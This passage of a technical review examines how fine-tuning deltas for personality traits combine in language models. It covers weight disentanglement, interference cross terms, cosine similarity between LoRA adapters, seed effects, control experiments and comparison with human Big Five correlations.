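Earlier researchers had suggested that deltas add because fine-tuning changes the weights very little, so the model responds to the change almost linearly. A linearised model makes this exact by replacing f with its tangent at the starting weights:

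f_lin(x; θ₀ + δ) = f(x; θ₀) + δ · ∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each weight, measured at θ₀. With two deltas, the change in output is

λ₁ δ₁ · ∇f(x) + λ₂ δ₂ · ∇f(x)

so the effects of any two deltas add perfectly. That still does not make the model disentangled. If x is a handwritten digit and δ₂ is the traffic-sign delta, the second term adds whatever the traffic-sign training happens to do to digits, and it could turn a 3 into an 8. To leave digits alone, the delta must satisfy

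δ₂ · ∇f(x) = 0 for every x in D₁

and δ₁ must satisfy the same condition on D₂. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proves that, for linearised models, this condition is equivalent to disentanglement between the two tasks.

Linearity is not necessary either, since each gₜ can be nonlinear. To test whether CLIP relied on it, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary deltas for eight image tasks to the linearised model. They also trained new deltas inside the linearised model from the start, which is called linearised fine-tuning. The table shows the average accuracy after adding all eight deltas to a smaller and a larger CLIP model, with the average share of single-task accuracy that remained after the addition in brackets.

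| Method | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary deltas, ordinary model | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary deltas, linearised model | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

Linearising the smaller model after ordinary training lowered accuracy by 14 points, so CLIP's nonlinear behaviour contributes a lot to the sum's success. But the linearised model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy, and its disentanglement error stayed low over a wider range of coefficients. Linearised fine-tuning did best on both measures. It also made subtraction more effective. The smaller model's accuracy on the task being removed fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary deltas, while accuracy on a control task was similar.

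The linearised model makes it easiest to see why tasks can stay separate. Training on one image x′ changes the model's output on another image x by an amount that depends on ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), known as the neural tangent kernel. If the kernel is near zero for a satellite image and a photograph of a car, training on one barely changes the output on the other. The team found this kind of separation in CLIP, where the kernel components that the model used to classify satellite images were much stronger on those images than on cars.

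Pre-training seems to create the separation. When the team fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of the smaller model, the copies averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but a model with their summed deltas scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model. T5, a small language model, also had a low-error region around its starting weights for film-review sentiment and question answering, so the effect is not limited to images.

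Those two language tasks have quite different inputs. But in BIG5-CHAT, the extraversion and agreeableness deltas come from the same 10,000 scenes, so the kernel cannot separate them by subject matter.

### Training deltas to interfere less

Linearised fine-tuning roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and the finished model takes two to three times as long to run. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that uses less memory and time. It trains only the weight matrices in the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens or image patches. These layers behaved more linearly than the model as a whole. Adding eight deltas trained this way to the smaller CLIP model gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiment.

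The gain was larger on a language model. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, averaged 85% accuracy over seven language tests when the seven deltas added to it came from attention-only training, compared with 78% for linearised training and 73% for ordinary training. Attention-only training took a quarter as long as linearised training.

The attention layers may not be the main reason the method works. When Jin and colleagues also trained CLIP's feed-forward layers and bias terms, the model with the summed weight changes still scored 77.8%, keeping most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The method would be easy to try on personality, though, because Sun and colleagues could repeat their ten runs, training only the attention layers.

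#### Giving tasks separate features

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (April 2026) proposes that disentanglement comes from task-feature specialisation, meaning that different tasks rely on different features within each layer. A feature here is one column of a weight matrix.

The paper proves that, in a linearised model, specialisation is sufficient for disentanglement. If task 2 does not use a column's feature, training on task 2 hardly changes that column. If task 2 does use the feature, then task 1 does not, so changing the column hardly affects the output on task 1's inputs. In both cases the column contributes almost nothing to δ₂ · ∇f(x), so the sum over all columns is near zero.

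A second proof shows that columns used by different tasks should be perpendicular. As evidence, the paper reports that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster around 90°. This is weak evidence, because most random columns with 768 entries would also be within about 4° of perpendicular to each other.

Since real tasks often share features, the paper adds a penalty, OrthoReg, to the training loss:

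L = L_task + μ Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The sum runs over layers, ΔW is the weight change in a layer, I is the identity matrix and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. With ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty raised the accuracy of the model with all eight deltas added from 70.3% to 73.4% for the smaller CLIP model and from 84.1% to 88.2% for the larger one. With attention-only training, the larger model improved from 87.8% to 90.4%. On one dataset, the penalty added 12% to training time, while linearised training added 78%.

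With the penalty, the larger model's sum kept 100.1% of single-task accuracy, up from 89.2% without it. The paper presents this as a sign that interference had almost disappeared, but much of the rise comes from comparing the sum with weaker single-task models. The sum's own accuracy improved by 4 points, while dividing it by the share kept suggests that single-task accuracy fell from about 94% to about 88%.

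The penalty may help less with traits. It acts within each delta, so two identical deltas could both satisfy it. The proof that different deltas become perpendicular assumes they are independent random draws, which poorly describes ten personalities trained on the same scenes. Trait adapters also cannot fully satisfy the penalty, because a rank-64 weight change can have at most 64 non-zero columns that are all perpendicular. But low-rank adapters still gained 2 to 4 points in the CLIP experiments, so partly satisfying the penalty may be enough.

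#### Penalising the interference directly

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise what a delta does to other tasks. In a linearised model, the average squared change that δ₂ makes to the outputs on task 1's inputs is

λ₂² δ₂ᵀG₁δ₂

where G₁ is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over those inputs, summed over the model's outputs. G₁ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store. The team approximates it with two small matrices per layer. Whoever trains task 1 can share these matrices instead of the training data.

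On the smaller CLIP model, with every coefficient set to 1, the sum reached 85.8% accuracy with the penalty, compared with 76.7% for plain linearised fine-tuning. The eight separate specialists averaged 90.9%. On six language tasks with T5, the penalty raised accuracy by less, from 76.9% to 78.7%, and a method that used the other tasks' data reached 81.3%.

The team also found that accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of coefficients. This helps with classification, where a larger coefficient can leave the chosen label unchanged. It would be a fault in a coefficient meant to control how strongly a model expresses a trait, because changing that coefficient should change the model's behaviour.

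The method has a more basic problem when used for personality. Suppose task 1 is agreeableness and δ₂ is the extraversion delta. Agreeableness matters in every conversation, so the penalty would discourage the extraversion delta from changing the model's output in any conversation.

### Traits share their inputs

The same problem affects the definition of disentanglement. Suppose a user writes, "My sister has just moved to a new city. What should I get her?" An extraverted assistant might suggest a housewarming party, and an agreeable one might ask how she is settling in. This message, like almost any other, belongs to the inputs of both traits.

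On task 1's inputs, the combined model must match the model with only δ₁, and on task 2's inputs it must match the model with only δ₂. If both traits apply to x, this means

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₁δ₁) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₂δ₂)

The extraversion model and the agreeableness model would have to give identical output. If the rule has to hold for every pair of coefficients, setting λ₁ = 0 shows that the agreeableness model would also have to give the same output as the starting model, so only trait deltas that don't change the output could satisfy the rule.

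A large disentanglement error between two trait deltas is not evidence of interference, because adding agreeableness to an extraverted model is supposed to change its replies. The disentanglement papers discussed here measured the error on image recognition and standard language tasks, not on trait deltas. The closest evidence is probably from Zhu and colleagues, who tested whether code, mathematics and safety deltas have additive effects on next-token probabilities.

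The original definition is still useful when the inputs differ. An extraversion delta should leave the answers to mathematics problems unchanged, and the disentanglement error between it and a mathematics delta could measure this on the mathematics inputs. The definition could also apply to narrower traits, such as a delta that makes the model orderly when planning a move and another that makes it gentle when marking an essay. But a model built from such narrow deltas would have a different character for each kind of request.

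#### Additivity as a replacement

The general formula for disentanglement suggests a better condition for traits. If two traits both apply to every input, g₀ is always zero and the formula becomes

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂) = g₁(x; λ₁δ₁) + g₂(x; λ₂δ₂)

With nothing left to confine each delta to its own inputs, what remains is additivity.

For personality, the natural quantity to add is the trait score, so the condition is that each delta affects only its own trait, as in the "independent dials" view. This independence replaces confinement, under which each delta affects only its own inputs.

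### The term that breaks additivity

Let s(a, b) be a model's score on one trait with coefficients a and b on two deltas. If the score changes smoothly with the weights, a second-order Taylor expansion around the starting model gives

s(a, b) ≈ s(0, 0) + a v·δ₁ + b v·δ₂ + ½a² δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + ½b² δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + ab δ₁ᵀHδ₂

Here v is the slope of the score with respect to each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the weights move. The terms containing only a are what the first delta does alone, including any bend in its response. The terms containing only b do the same for the second delta. None of these stops the effects from adding. Only the last term needs both deltas:

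s(a, b) − s(a, 0) − s(0, b) + s(0, 0) ≈ ab δ₁ᵀHδ₂

This cross term measures how much one delta changes the model's sensitivity to the other. For example, an agreeable model may already sound sociable, so an extraversion delta adds less. The coefficients multiply because the change in sensitivity grows with b and applies to a movement of size a.

With the partly invented extraversion scores used earlier to illustrate interference, the cross term is 4.2 − 4.5 − 3.2 + 2.8 = −0.7 points. If the second-order approximation held, halving both coefficients would shrink the cross term to a quarter of its size, about −0.18, but would shrink the separate effects only by about half. At coefficients of 0.4, the cross term would be −0.11, which could easily be lost in a questionnaire's noise. Weak mixtures therefore tend to look more additive than strong ones, and an additive result at 0.4 is little evidence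 that the effects will add at full strength.

With five deltas there are ten cross terms. They may help explain why the experiments on Llama found that damage depends on the sum of the coefficients. Let s be a competence score, and suppose that the shared component dominates, so that every δᵢᵀHδⱼ has about the same value h. The second-order terms then add up to

½(λ₁ + … + λ₅)²h

One delta with a coefficient of 2 and five deltas with coefficients of 0.4 would both give 2h, while five deltas with coefficients of 0.5 would give 3.1h. If the parts specific to each trait dominated instead, the cross terms could have different signs and partly cancel, so the sum of the coefficients would be a worse guide.

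#### Two sources of curvature

A trait score depends on the weights only through the model's outputs, so the cross term has two parts:

δ₁ᵀHδ₂ = (Jδ₁)ᵀS(Jδ₂) + Σᵢ rᵢ δ₁ᵀHᵢδ₂

J is the matrix of output slopes, so Jδ₁ is the first-order change that the first delta makes to the outputs. S is the curvature of the score with respect to the outputs, and rᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to output i. Hᵢ is the curvature of output i with respect to the weights. Porrello and colleagues use the same split for a training loss.

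Linearised fine-tuning makes a model's outputs linear in its weights, but trait scores may still not add because of how those outputs are scored. Two deltas will still look less than additive if the score flattens out near 5, or if the judge gives a warm reply credit for sociability.

#### What the expansion says about averaging and training

Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning*, apply the same expansion to a model's training loss, with coefficients wᵢ that are never negative and sum to 1. They show that, to second order, the combined model's loss equals the weighted average of the separate models' losses minus

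½ Σ wᵢwⱼ (δᵢ − δⱼ)ᵀH(δᵢ − δⱼ)

where the sum covers each pair once and H now contains the second derivatives of the loss. If the starting model is at a minimum of the loss, this quantity cannot be negative, so the combined model does at least as well as the average of the separate ones.

That supports averaging, but it gives little assurance to someone adding five traits at strengths that total 2. The assumption about the starting model is also doubtful for personality. Fine-tuning an ordinary assistant on extraverted dialogue changes it, so it was not already at a minimum of the loss on that dialogue.

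The amount of training should matter too. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that a sum of deltas differs from joint training on all tasks only by terms of second order and higher, which depend on curvature. If each delta came from a single gradient step over its whole dataset, the sum would exactly equal one joint step. After that step the two differ, because each separate run calculates its next gradient at different weights. Lightly trained trait deltas may therefore add better than heavily trained ones, though they will also express their traits less strongly.

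#### Estimating the cross terms

H is too large to write out for a model with billions of weights, but estimating the cross terms takes only a few measurements. *MAP* (2024) fits the second-order formula directly to the scores of merged models, using about 20 pairs of coefficients for two tasks. With two deltas, the formula for a trait score has six unknowns: the starting score, two slopes, two curvatures and one cross term. With five deltas, it has 21, including ten cross terms.

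The 128 mixtures made by Sun and colleagues already provide much of the data for this. They used separate deltas for the two poles of each trait, so the formula with one delta per trait does not apply exactly. But the scores can still show whether switching from low to high extraversion has a smaller effect in agreeable models than in disagreeable ones, and the other nine pairs of traits can be compared in the same way.

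## What the cosine between two trait deltas measures

The cosine similarity between two deltas can be computed from the weights alone, which takes much less work than fitting the cross terms, where dozens of mixtures must be built and scored. However, it depends on much besides the traits, which limits its use as a forecast of interference. Deltas for opposite poles of a trait have positive cosines in one published collection and negative cosines in another. Two adapters trained on the same data for the same trait can have a cosine of only 0.02.

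### Computing the cosine

One first flattens each delta, which means writing all its entries in a single long list. The cosine is then

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖)

The inner product δ₁ · δ₂ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of δ · δ.

Low-rank adapters allow a shortcut that avoids building the full matrices. If two adapters change a weight matrix by B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, their inner product for that matrix is

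the sum of all entries of (B₁ᵀB₂) ∘ (A₁A₂ᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Adding this up over all the matrices gives δ₁ · δ₂ exactly, and comparing an adapter with itself gives its squared length. At rank 64, B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ have only 4,096 entries each, far fewer than the full matrices. Flattening the factors A and B themselves would be a mistake, because flipping both their signs, which leaves the delta unchanged, would turn a cosine of 1 into −1.

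Doubling a delta does not change its cosines, so a cosine says nothing about how strong either delta is. Length does affect how much each layer counts. If cosₗ is the cosine within layer l alone, then

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = Σ wₗ cosₗ, where wₗ = ‖δ₁ˡ‖‖δ₂ˡ‖ / (‖δ₁‖‖δ₂‖)

The layers that training changed most therefore dominate the result, and leaving out some types of layer can change it.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found signs of such differences between layer types. Some of the adapters learned to prefer harmful replies, and others learned to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier using only the attention layers' query matrices could not tell the two groups apart, while one using only the value matrices did fairly well. This is weak evidence because the test set had only five adapters.

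### Why opposite traits can point the same way

Sun and colleagues trained their deltas to imitate dialogue, and the cosines were above 0.3 even between deltas for opposite poles of a trait. In *Persona Cartography*, which used preference pairs, every amplifier has a negative cosine with its own suppressor. A simple model shows how the training method could produce this difference.

As before, let an extraverted reply change the weights by c + t and an introverted one by c − t, where the shared part c includes conversational style and is perpendicular to the trait part t. Imitation produces exactly these two deltas, and their cosine is

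(‖c‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine between deltas for opposite poles of a trait is positive whenever the shared part is longer than the trait part. For a cosine of 0.3, the shared part must make up 65% of each delta's squared length. The figure was 30% in the earlier example because we assumed the trait parts were perpendicular, which suits different traits better than opposite poles.

DPO trains on the contrast between two replies, so if the rejected one shows the opposite pole, the changes are roughly

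high extraversion: (c + t) − (c − t) = 2t  
low extraversion: (c − t) − (c + t) = −2t

When the teacher writes both the chosen and rejected replies, its style c cancels, and the deltas for a trait t and its opposite have a cosine of −1. If the rejected reply comes from the model being trained, which has its own style s, the deltas are c − s + t and c − s − t, so both contain the style difference c − s.

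*Persona Cartography* reports some support for this explanation from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The analysis covered the ten Llama adapters and the unmodified model. Along the first four directions, amplifiers and their suppressors lay on opposite sides of the unmodified model. Adapters trained without the teacher-written pairs did not show this pattern.

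The cancellation was incomplete, as expected from a recipe that ends with supervised training. Some of the adapters still had high cosines with each other, and the last of the ten directions separated the unmodified model from all the adapters. The shared part could be large even though this direction came last, because only one of the eleven points lacks it. The team tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, but the adapters lost their traits.

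### The persona-curvature adapters

The persona-curvature project (September 2026) trained the same traits both ways. Each of its 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B targets one adjective, such as "kind" or "careless". A hundred of the adjectives come from psychologist Lewis Goldberg's Big Five markers, which assign each word to a trait and a pole. The other 34 come from a broader lexicon.

For each adjective, a teacher model wrote a short constitution, then wrote both replies in every preference pair, one in character and one showing the opposite trait. All the adapters trained on the same 445 prompts and started from the same random values. The objective was DPO plus a small supervised term and a penalty for departing from the starting model's predictions.

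The project's records need to be read with some care because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compiled the persona-curvature wiki (2026) from the project's files, and the summary post, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), is an unfinished draft. However, the wiki lists the project's errors and the places where its files disagree.

After preference training, adapters for the same pole of a Big Five trait had an average cosine of 0.24, and adapters for opposite poles averaged −0.08. The project then gave every trait a second stage of supervised training on transcripts of the model reflecting and conversing in character. The adapters from that stage averaged 0.19 for the same pole and 0.12 for opposite poles, according to the wiki's *Structure of the stage-two adapter space*. The training text changed along with the objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the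 objective, but the difference is in the direction the simple model predicts.

The part common to all the adapters made up 8% of their average squared length after the first stage and 15% after the second. To test what this shared part does, the project added the second stage's common direction to the unmodified model. Replies that had offered advice became first-person speech such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now", and the share of in-character replies rose from 0% to 46%. The first stage's average adapter had the same effect at half the weight. This fits Sun and colleagues' suggestion that every delta teaches the model to express itself in conversation.

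Length matters again when the two stages are merged. The second-stage deltas are about four times as long as the first-stage ones, so the project added them at a coefficient of 0.25 to give the two stages equal weight in the merged adapter. Opposite poles should then have a cosine of about 0.02, halfway between the first stage's −0.08 and the second stage's 0.12. At a coefficient of 1, the second stage would dominate and the cosine would be about 0.11. A small enough coefficient would make the cosine negative.

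#### Cosines and training text

Much of the pattern may come from the training text. For an earlier collection of 100 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B (see *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*), the project used a text-embedding model to convert each trait's training replies into vectors. With the preferred replies alone, opposite poles had a cosine of 0.79, because all the replies sounded like a helpful assistant. After the project subtracted the vectors for the rejected replies, the cosine was −0.25, close to the −0.21 between the adapters themselves.

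After the project subtracted the average from both sets, the cosines in the text correlated at 0.91 with the cosines in the weights. The adapters' cosines therefore added little to what one could learn from reading the data about how the traits compare.

Overlapping prompts can also raise a cosine. If the adapters for "kind" and "warm" were both trained on questions about friends, while "neat" was trained on questions about offices, the first two might look similar because of their shared subject. The project avoided this in the earlier collection by keeping only the 214 prompts that all 100 traits had in common, which removed 16% of the data.

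### Subtracting the mean delta

If every delta contains the same shared part, subtracting the average delta from each one removes it. Take four deltas with a shared part of length 2 and a trait part of length 1:

high extraversion: (2, 1, 0)  
low extraversion: (2, −1, 0)  
high agreeableness: (2, 0, 1)  
low agreeableness: (2, 0, −1)

Their mean is (2, 0, 0). The table shows the cosines before and after subtracting it, and what happens if the low-agreeableness delta is missing from the set.

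| Pair | Original | Mean of all four subtracted | Mean of three subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low extraversion | 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| High extraversion and high agreeableness | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Subtracting the mean recovers the intended structure when all four deltas are included. With only three, the mean also contains some agreeableness, so subtracting it makes agreeableness look opposed to extraversion. Agreeableness also has a cosine of −0.32 with low extraversion. The persona-curvature adjectives are similarly unbalanced, with 6 words for high emotional stability and 14 for low, so their mean probably leans slightly towards neuroticism.

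In the Qwen2.5-3B collection, subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine from 0.45 to 0.38 for deltas toward the same pole of a trait, from −0.21 to −0.34 for opposite poles, and from 0.10 to −0.01 for different traits. These changes are moderate because preference training had already cancelled much of the shared part. Subtracting the mean would probably change the cosines between Sun and colleagues' deltas more.

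Subtracting the mean from a set of deltas tends to lower their cosines, especially when the set is small. If the set has only two deltas, their cosine becomes −1, and ten perpendicular deltas of equal length end up with cosines of −0.11. A slightly negative cosine between centred Big Five deltas is therefore no evidence that the traits oppose each other.

### The effect of random starting values

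A low-rank adapter starts with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B. In the persona-curvature adapters, training moved A by only about 1.5% of its length. Each adapter could therefore respond only to the input directions in its random A.

Suppose G is the weight change that would best produce a trait. With A nearly fixed, training learns roughly GP, where P keeps r random directions out of d inputs and discards the rest. On average, two runs with different random values then have

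‖GP₁‖² ≈ ‖GP₂‖² ≈ (r/d)‖G‖²  
GP₁ · GP₂ ≈ (r/d)²‖G‖²

Dividing the second line by the first gives a cosine of r/d. With rank 64 and 2,560 inputs, the cosine is 0.025, even though both runs were learning the same thing.

To test this, the project retrained 40 traits on the same data with new random values and a new data order. The table compares the result with three other repeats of a single trait. The last row comes from persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, a set of four runs on identical data.

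| Adapters | What changed between runs | Cosine for the same trait |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, rank 16 | Data order | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, rank 16 | Starting values | about 0.013 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, rank 64 | Starting values and data order | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rank 4 | Random seed | about 0.12 |

The Llama result is far above the 0.001 that r/d predicts for rank 4 and 4,096 inputs, probably because training moved A much further. So the formula is a guide only for lightly trained adapters.

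The cosine of 0.018 between two trainings of the same trait should be judged against a limit of about 0.025, the most one can expect between runs, whereas cosines inside one run can reach 1. The project at first read 0.018 as a failure to reproduce anything. Its analysis program required two trainings of the same trait to have a higher cosine than two related traits from a single run, whose median cosine was 0.247. When this test failed, the program printed the verdict that the geometry was "seed noise". The project later withdrew the verdict because the test had ignored the difference in limits.

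A fairer comparison uses only cosines between runs. Across seeds, different traits had an average cosine of less than 0.002, about a tenth of the figure for the same trait. Each of the 40 retrained adapters was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133. The relative similarities between traits also reproduced almost perfectly. If "kind" was closer to "warm" than to "neat" in one run, it was in the other too, although the cosines between runs were much smaller. The correlation was about 0.99, or 0.997 according to the wiki's *Full OCT persona replication*. According to *Source contradictions*, two project files give different counts of the pairs averaged but the same averages.

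Cosines between low-rank adapters are comparable only if the adapters started from the same random values. An extraversion adapter from one group and an agreeableness adapter from another will probably have a cosine near zero, whatever the two have in common. Sun and colleagues did not have this problem because they trained all the weights directly and started every run from the same Llama model.

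### The shuffled and permuted controls

The pattern inside one run could still come from the shared prompts, format and starting values. To check this, the project trained two control sets of 100 adapters each, which the wiki describes in *The null control arms*. For the shuffled set, it swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each trait's pairs, which left the text unchanged but gave the adapter no consistent trait to learn. For the permuted set, it gave each adjective another adjective's data, so the adapter named "active", for example, learned to be thrifty.

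The first column below is the average cosine within a Big Five trait, with the sign reversed for opposite poles, minus the average cosine between traits. The project removed the largest shared direction before calculating this difference. The second column is an estimate of how many directions the adapters spread over.

| Set | Within-trait minus between-trait cosine | Effective number of directions |
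|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.122 | 26 |
| Shuffled | 0.000 | 99 |
| Permuted | 0.008 | 24 |

The shuffled adapters spread over nearly as many directions as 100 adapters can, so the shared set-up does not create the pattern by itself. The permuted adapters have as much structure as the real ones, but that structure does not match their names. This was almost guaranteed, since an adapter should follow its data, so the permuted control mainly guards against errors in the analysis. Neither control can separate a trait from other regular features of its training text. For example, if the teacher always wrote kind characters in long sentences, a pattern caused by sentence length would pass both tests.

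The project first trained all its controls without the supervised term and the penalty, then retrained the shuffled and permuted sets after the omission was discovered. The main results barely changed, with the permuted difference going from 0.0075 to 0.0080. One secondary result did change, as grouping the retrained shuffled adapters by similarity matched the Big Five slightly better than chance. This change remains unexplained.

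### What a cosine can predict

Cosines do determine how far a sum of deltas moves the weights, as in the earlier example with five. Within one set of adapters, they also roughly predict how similar two deltas' effects on behaviour will be. The persona-curvature project added each of 72 evenly spread directions to the unmodified Qwen model and had another model score the replies on the Big Five. The wider the angle between two directions, the more the replies' scores tended to differ (rank correlation 0.65).

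Weight geometry can also correlate with harmful behavior. Paul trained a classifier to estimate from the weights alone how far an adapter had drifted from healthy ones, and its estimates correlated at 0.72 with the rate at which 24 adapted models complied with harmful requests. But the classifier failed on adapters made by another method, which wrote activation-steering directions into the weights. It scored all of these adapters as healthier than every drifted DPO adapter, although models using them could no longer write coherent text.

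A low cosine is poor evidence that two deltas have different effects. The two training stages of the persona-curvature project started from different random values, and the deltas they produced for the same trait had an average cosine of 0.0002. Yet adding the second stage to the first moved the model further towards the intended trait in eight of ten cases. Two neuroticism adapters trained from different seeds would presumably also reinforce each other, much like doubling one adapter, despite being nearly perpendicular.

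The cosine between two deltas also can't give the size of a cross-trait effect, because it is a single number and the two deltas often affect each other's traits by different amounts. In the Qwen retraining of the *Persona Cartography* adapters, for example, the extraversion amplifier raised agreeableness far more than the agreeableness amplifier raised extraversion.

The cosine measures interference even less directly. To second order, interference depends on δ₁ᵀHδ₂, while the cosine depends on δ₁ᵀδ₂, which omits H and therefore how the model responds. Some measure of interference is needed, because the effects of the persona-curvature project's own Big Five directions did not add well when the directions were mixed. Across ten mixtures, the median gap between the actual and the predicted effect was 53% of the prediction, about 2.5 times what noise in the judge's scores would explain.

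Retraining the five *Persona Cartography* amplifiers, each from a different set of random starting values, would be an easy way to test whether overlap in the weights causes the damage seen with five traits. This should bring the cosines between them close to zero without changing what each one does. If Llama still lost accuracy once the coefficients summed to more than about 2, the cause would have to be what the adapters do to the model's behaviour, and making the deltas perpendicular would not prevent it.

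## Whether the pattern of cosines follows human trait correlations

If cosines between trait deltas followed the correlations between traits in people, a developer could use psychologists' tables of those correlations to guess which deltas will overlap before training them. For example, anxious people tend to be less extraverted, so the deltas for neuroticism and extraversion would point in partly opposite directions, and adding both would cancel some of each. Nobody appears to have checked this for a full set of Big Five deltas. Indirect evidence suggests that adapters group trait words roughly as people do, but that the five groups relate to each other differently than they do in people.

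### How the Big Five correlate in people

Psychologists designed the Big Five to be independent, but people's scores on them correlate. The largest source of figures used here is *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), a meta-analysis of 212 samples with 144,117 people in total. It found two broader factors. Stability combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and plasticity combines openness and extraversion. These two factors also correlate, which puts a single general factor above them. People who score well on one trait tend to score somewhat well on the others.

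*The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reused these correlations and added a measure of resilience. A model with five independent traits scored 0.54 on a fit index where 1 is perfect, and a model with stability, plasticity and a general factor scored 0.97. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017) covers 21 datasets and leaves models with uncorrelated traits out of its comparison because they fitted so badly every time.

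The correlations are still modest. In a sample described in *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality*, stability and plasticity correlated at only 0.19. The largest component of the five trait scores explained 38% of their variance. If all ten pairs of traits were equally correlated, a correlation of about 0.22 would produce that figure.

In *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, a study of 884 people, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness correlated positively with each other and negatively with neuroticism. Openness correlated more weakly with the other four traits.

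#### Real differences or flattering answers

Psychologists disagree about why the traits correlate. One explanation is that some people are more socially effective, which makes them warmer, calmer and more organised. The other is that some people describe themselves more favourably. Someone who picks every flattering answer will score high on all five traits (with neuroticism reversed), whatever their actual personality.

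Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, favour the first explanation. They point out that the general factor predicts supervisors' ratings of job performance, classmates' ratings of likability, and how often people are arrested, which flattering answers on a questionnaire would not obviously predict. But their meta-analysis also fits the second explanation, because the general factor correlated at 0.85 with self-rated emotional intelligence and at only 0.28 with emotional intelligence measured by ability tests.

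Questionnaire wording also affects how human traits correlate. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020), in *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*, separated items about how competently someone does something from items that only describe what they do. Answers to the competence items produced a general factor across the traits.

Both explanations are probably partly right. *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) reports that a general tendency to rate favourably contributes to the correlations, but that comparisons of different rating methods also support the broader factors. Researchers can separate the two by asking several people about the same person, as Schimmack and Hyunji Kim did with 458 students and their parents. They used a "halo" factor to represent flattering self-ratings.

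A language model could learn how traits go together in people's behaviour or how they go together in people's descriptions of themselves, so the cosines could be compared with either pattern.

### What a cosine would need to mirror a correlation

A human correlation describes how two traits vary together across people. Each person contributes the product of their two standardised scores, much as each weight contributes the product of its two changes to a cosine. Because the arithmetic is almost the same, researchers can apply the same statistical methods to both, but the cosine describes how two training runs changed one model.

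Human correlations could still enter through the training text. Suppose two traits correlate at r. Someone one standard deviation above average on trait 1 will then, on average, be r standard deviations above average on trait 2. If the training replies for each trait come from typical people who are high on it, and the model has separate perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1 for the two traits, the deltas are roughly

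δ₁ = u₁ + r u₂  
δ₂ = r u₁ + u₂

and their cosine is

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = 2r / (1 + r²)

A correlation of 0.22 would give a cosine of 0.42, and a correlation of 0.3 would give 0.55. So even in this ideal case, the cosines would be nearly twice the correlations. At best, one could expect the order of the pairs by cosine to be similar to their order by correlation.

Real deltas may not meet these conditions. If the teacher model in *Persona Cartography* followed its constitutions and kept the other four traits perfectly constant, δ₁ would be u₁, δ₂ would be u₂, and the cosine would be zero regardless of how the traits correlate in people. Deltas trained on BIG5-CHAT are more likely to meet the conditions, because its generators learned from posts by real people, which reflect the writers' other traits as well as the labeled one. But these deltas also share a component that raises all their cosines.

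In *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives*, Hussain, Italiya and colleagues (2026) divided transcripts of interviews with real people into thirds by the speaker's score on each Big Five trait, then trained a Mistral-7B adapter on each third, for 15 adapters in total. When they plotted the weight changes in two dimensions, low neuroticism was near high openness, and high agreeableness was near the middle level of neuroticism. They take this as a sign that the weights reflect how traits vary together in people, but they did not compare the distances with human correlations. It is also odd that low neuroticism and high openness were close, since openness has some of the weakest correlations with other traits in people.

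The design would reproduce some of the human trait correlations automatically, because the same person's transcript can be in the training data for several adapters. If two traits were unrelated, a third of the people in the top third for one would also be in the top third for the other. With a correlation of 0.3, the share would be about 46%. Two adapters could therefore be similar because they were trained on many of the same interviews.

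### Factor analysis of the 134 adapters

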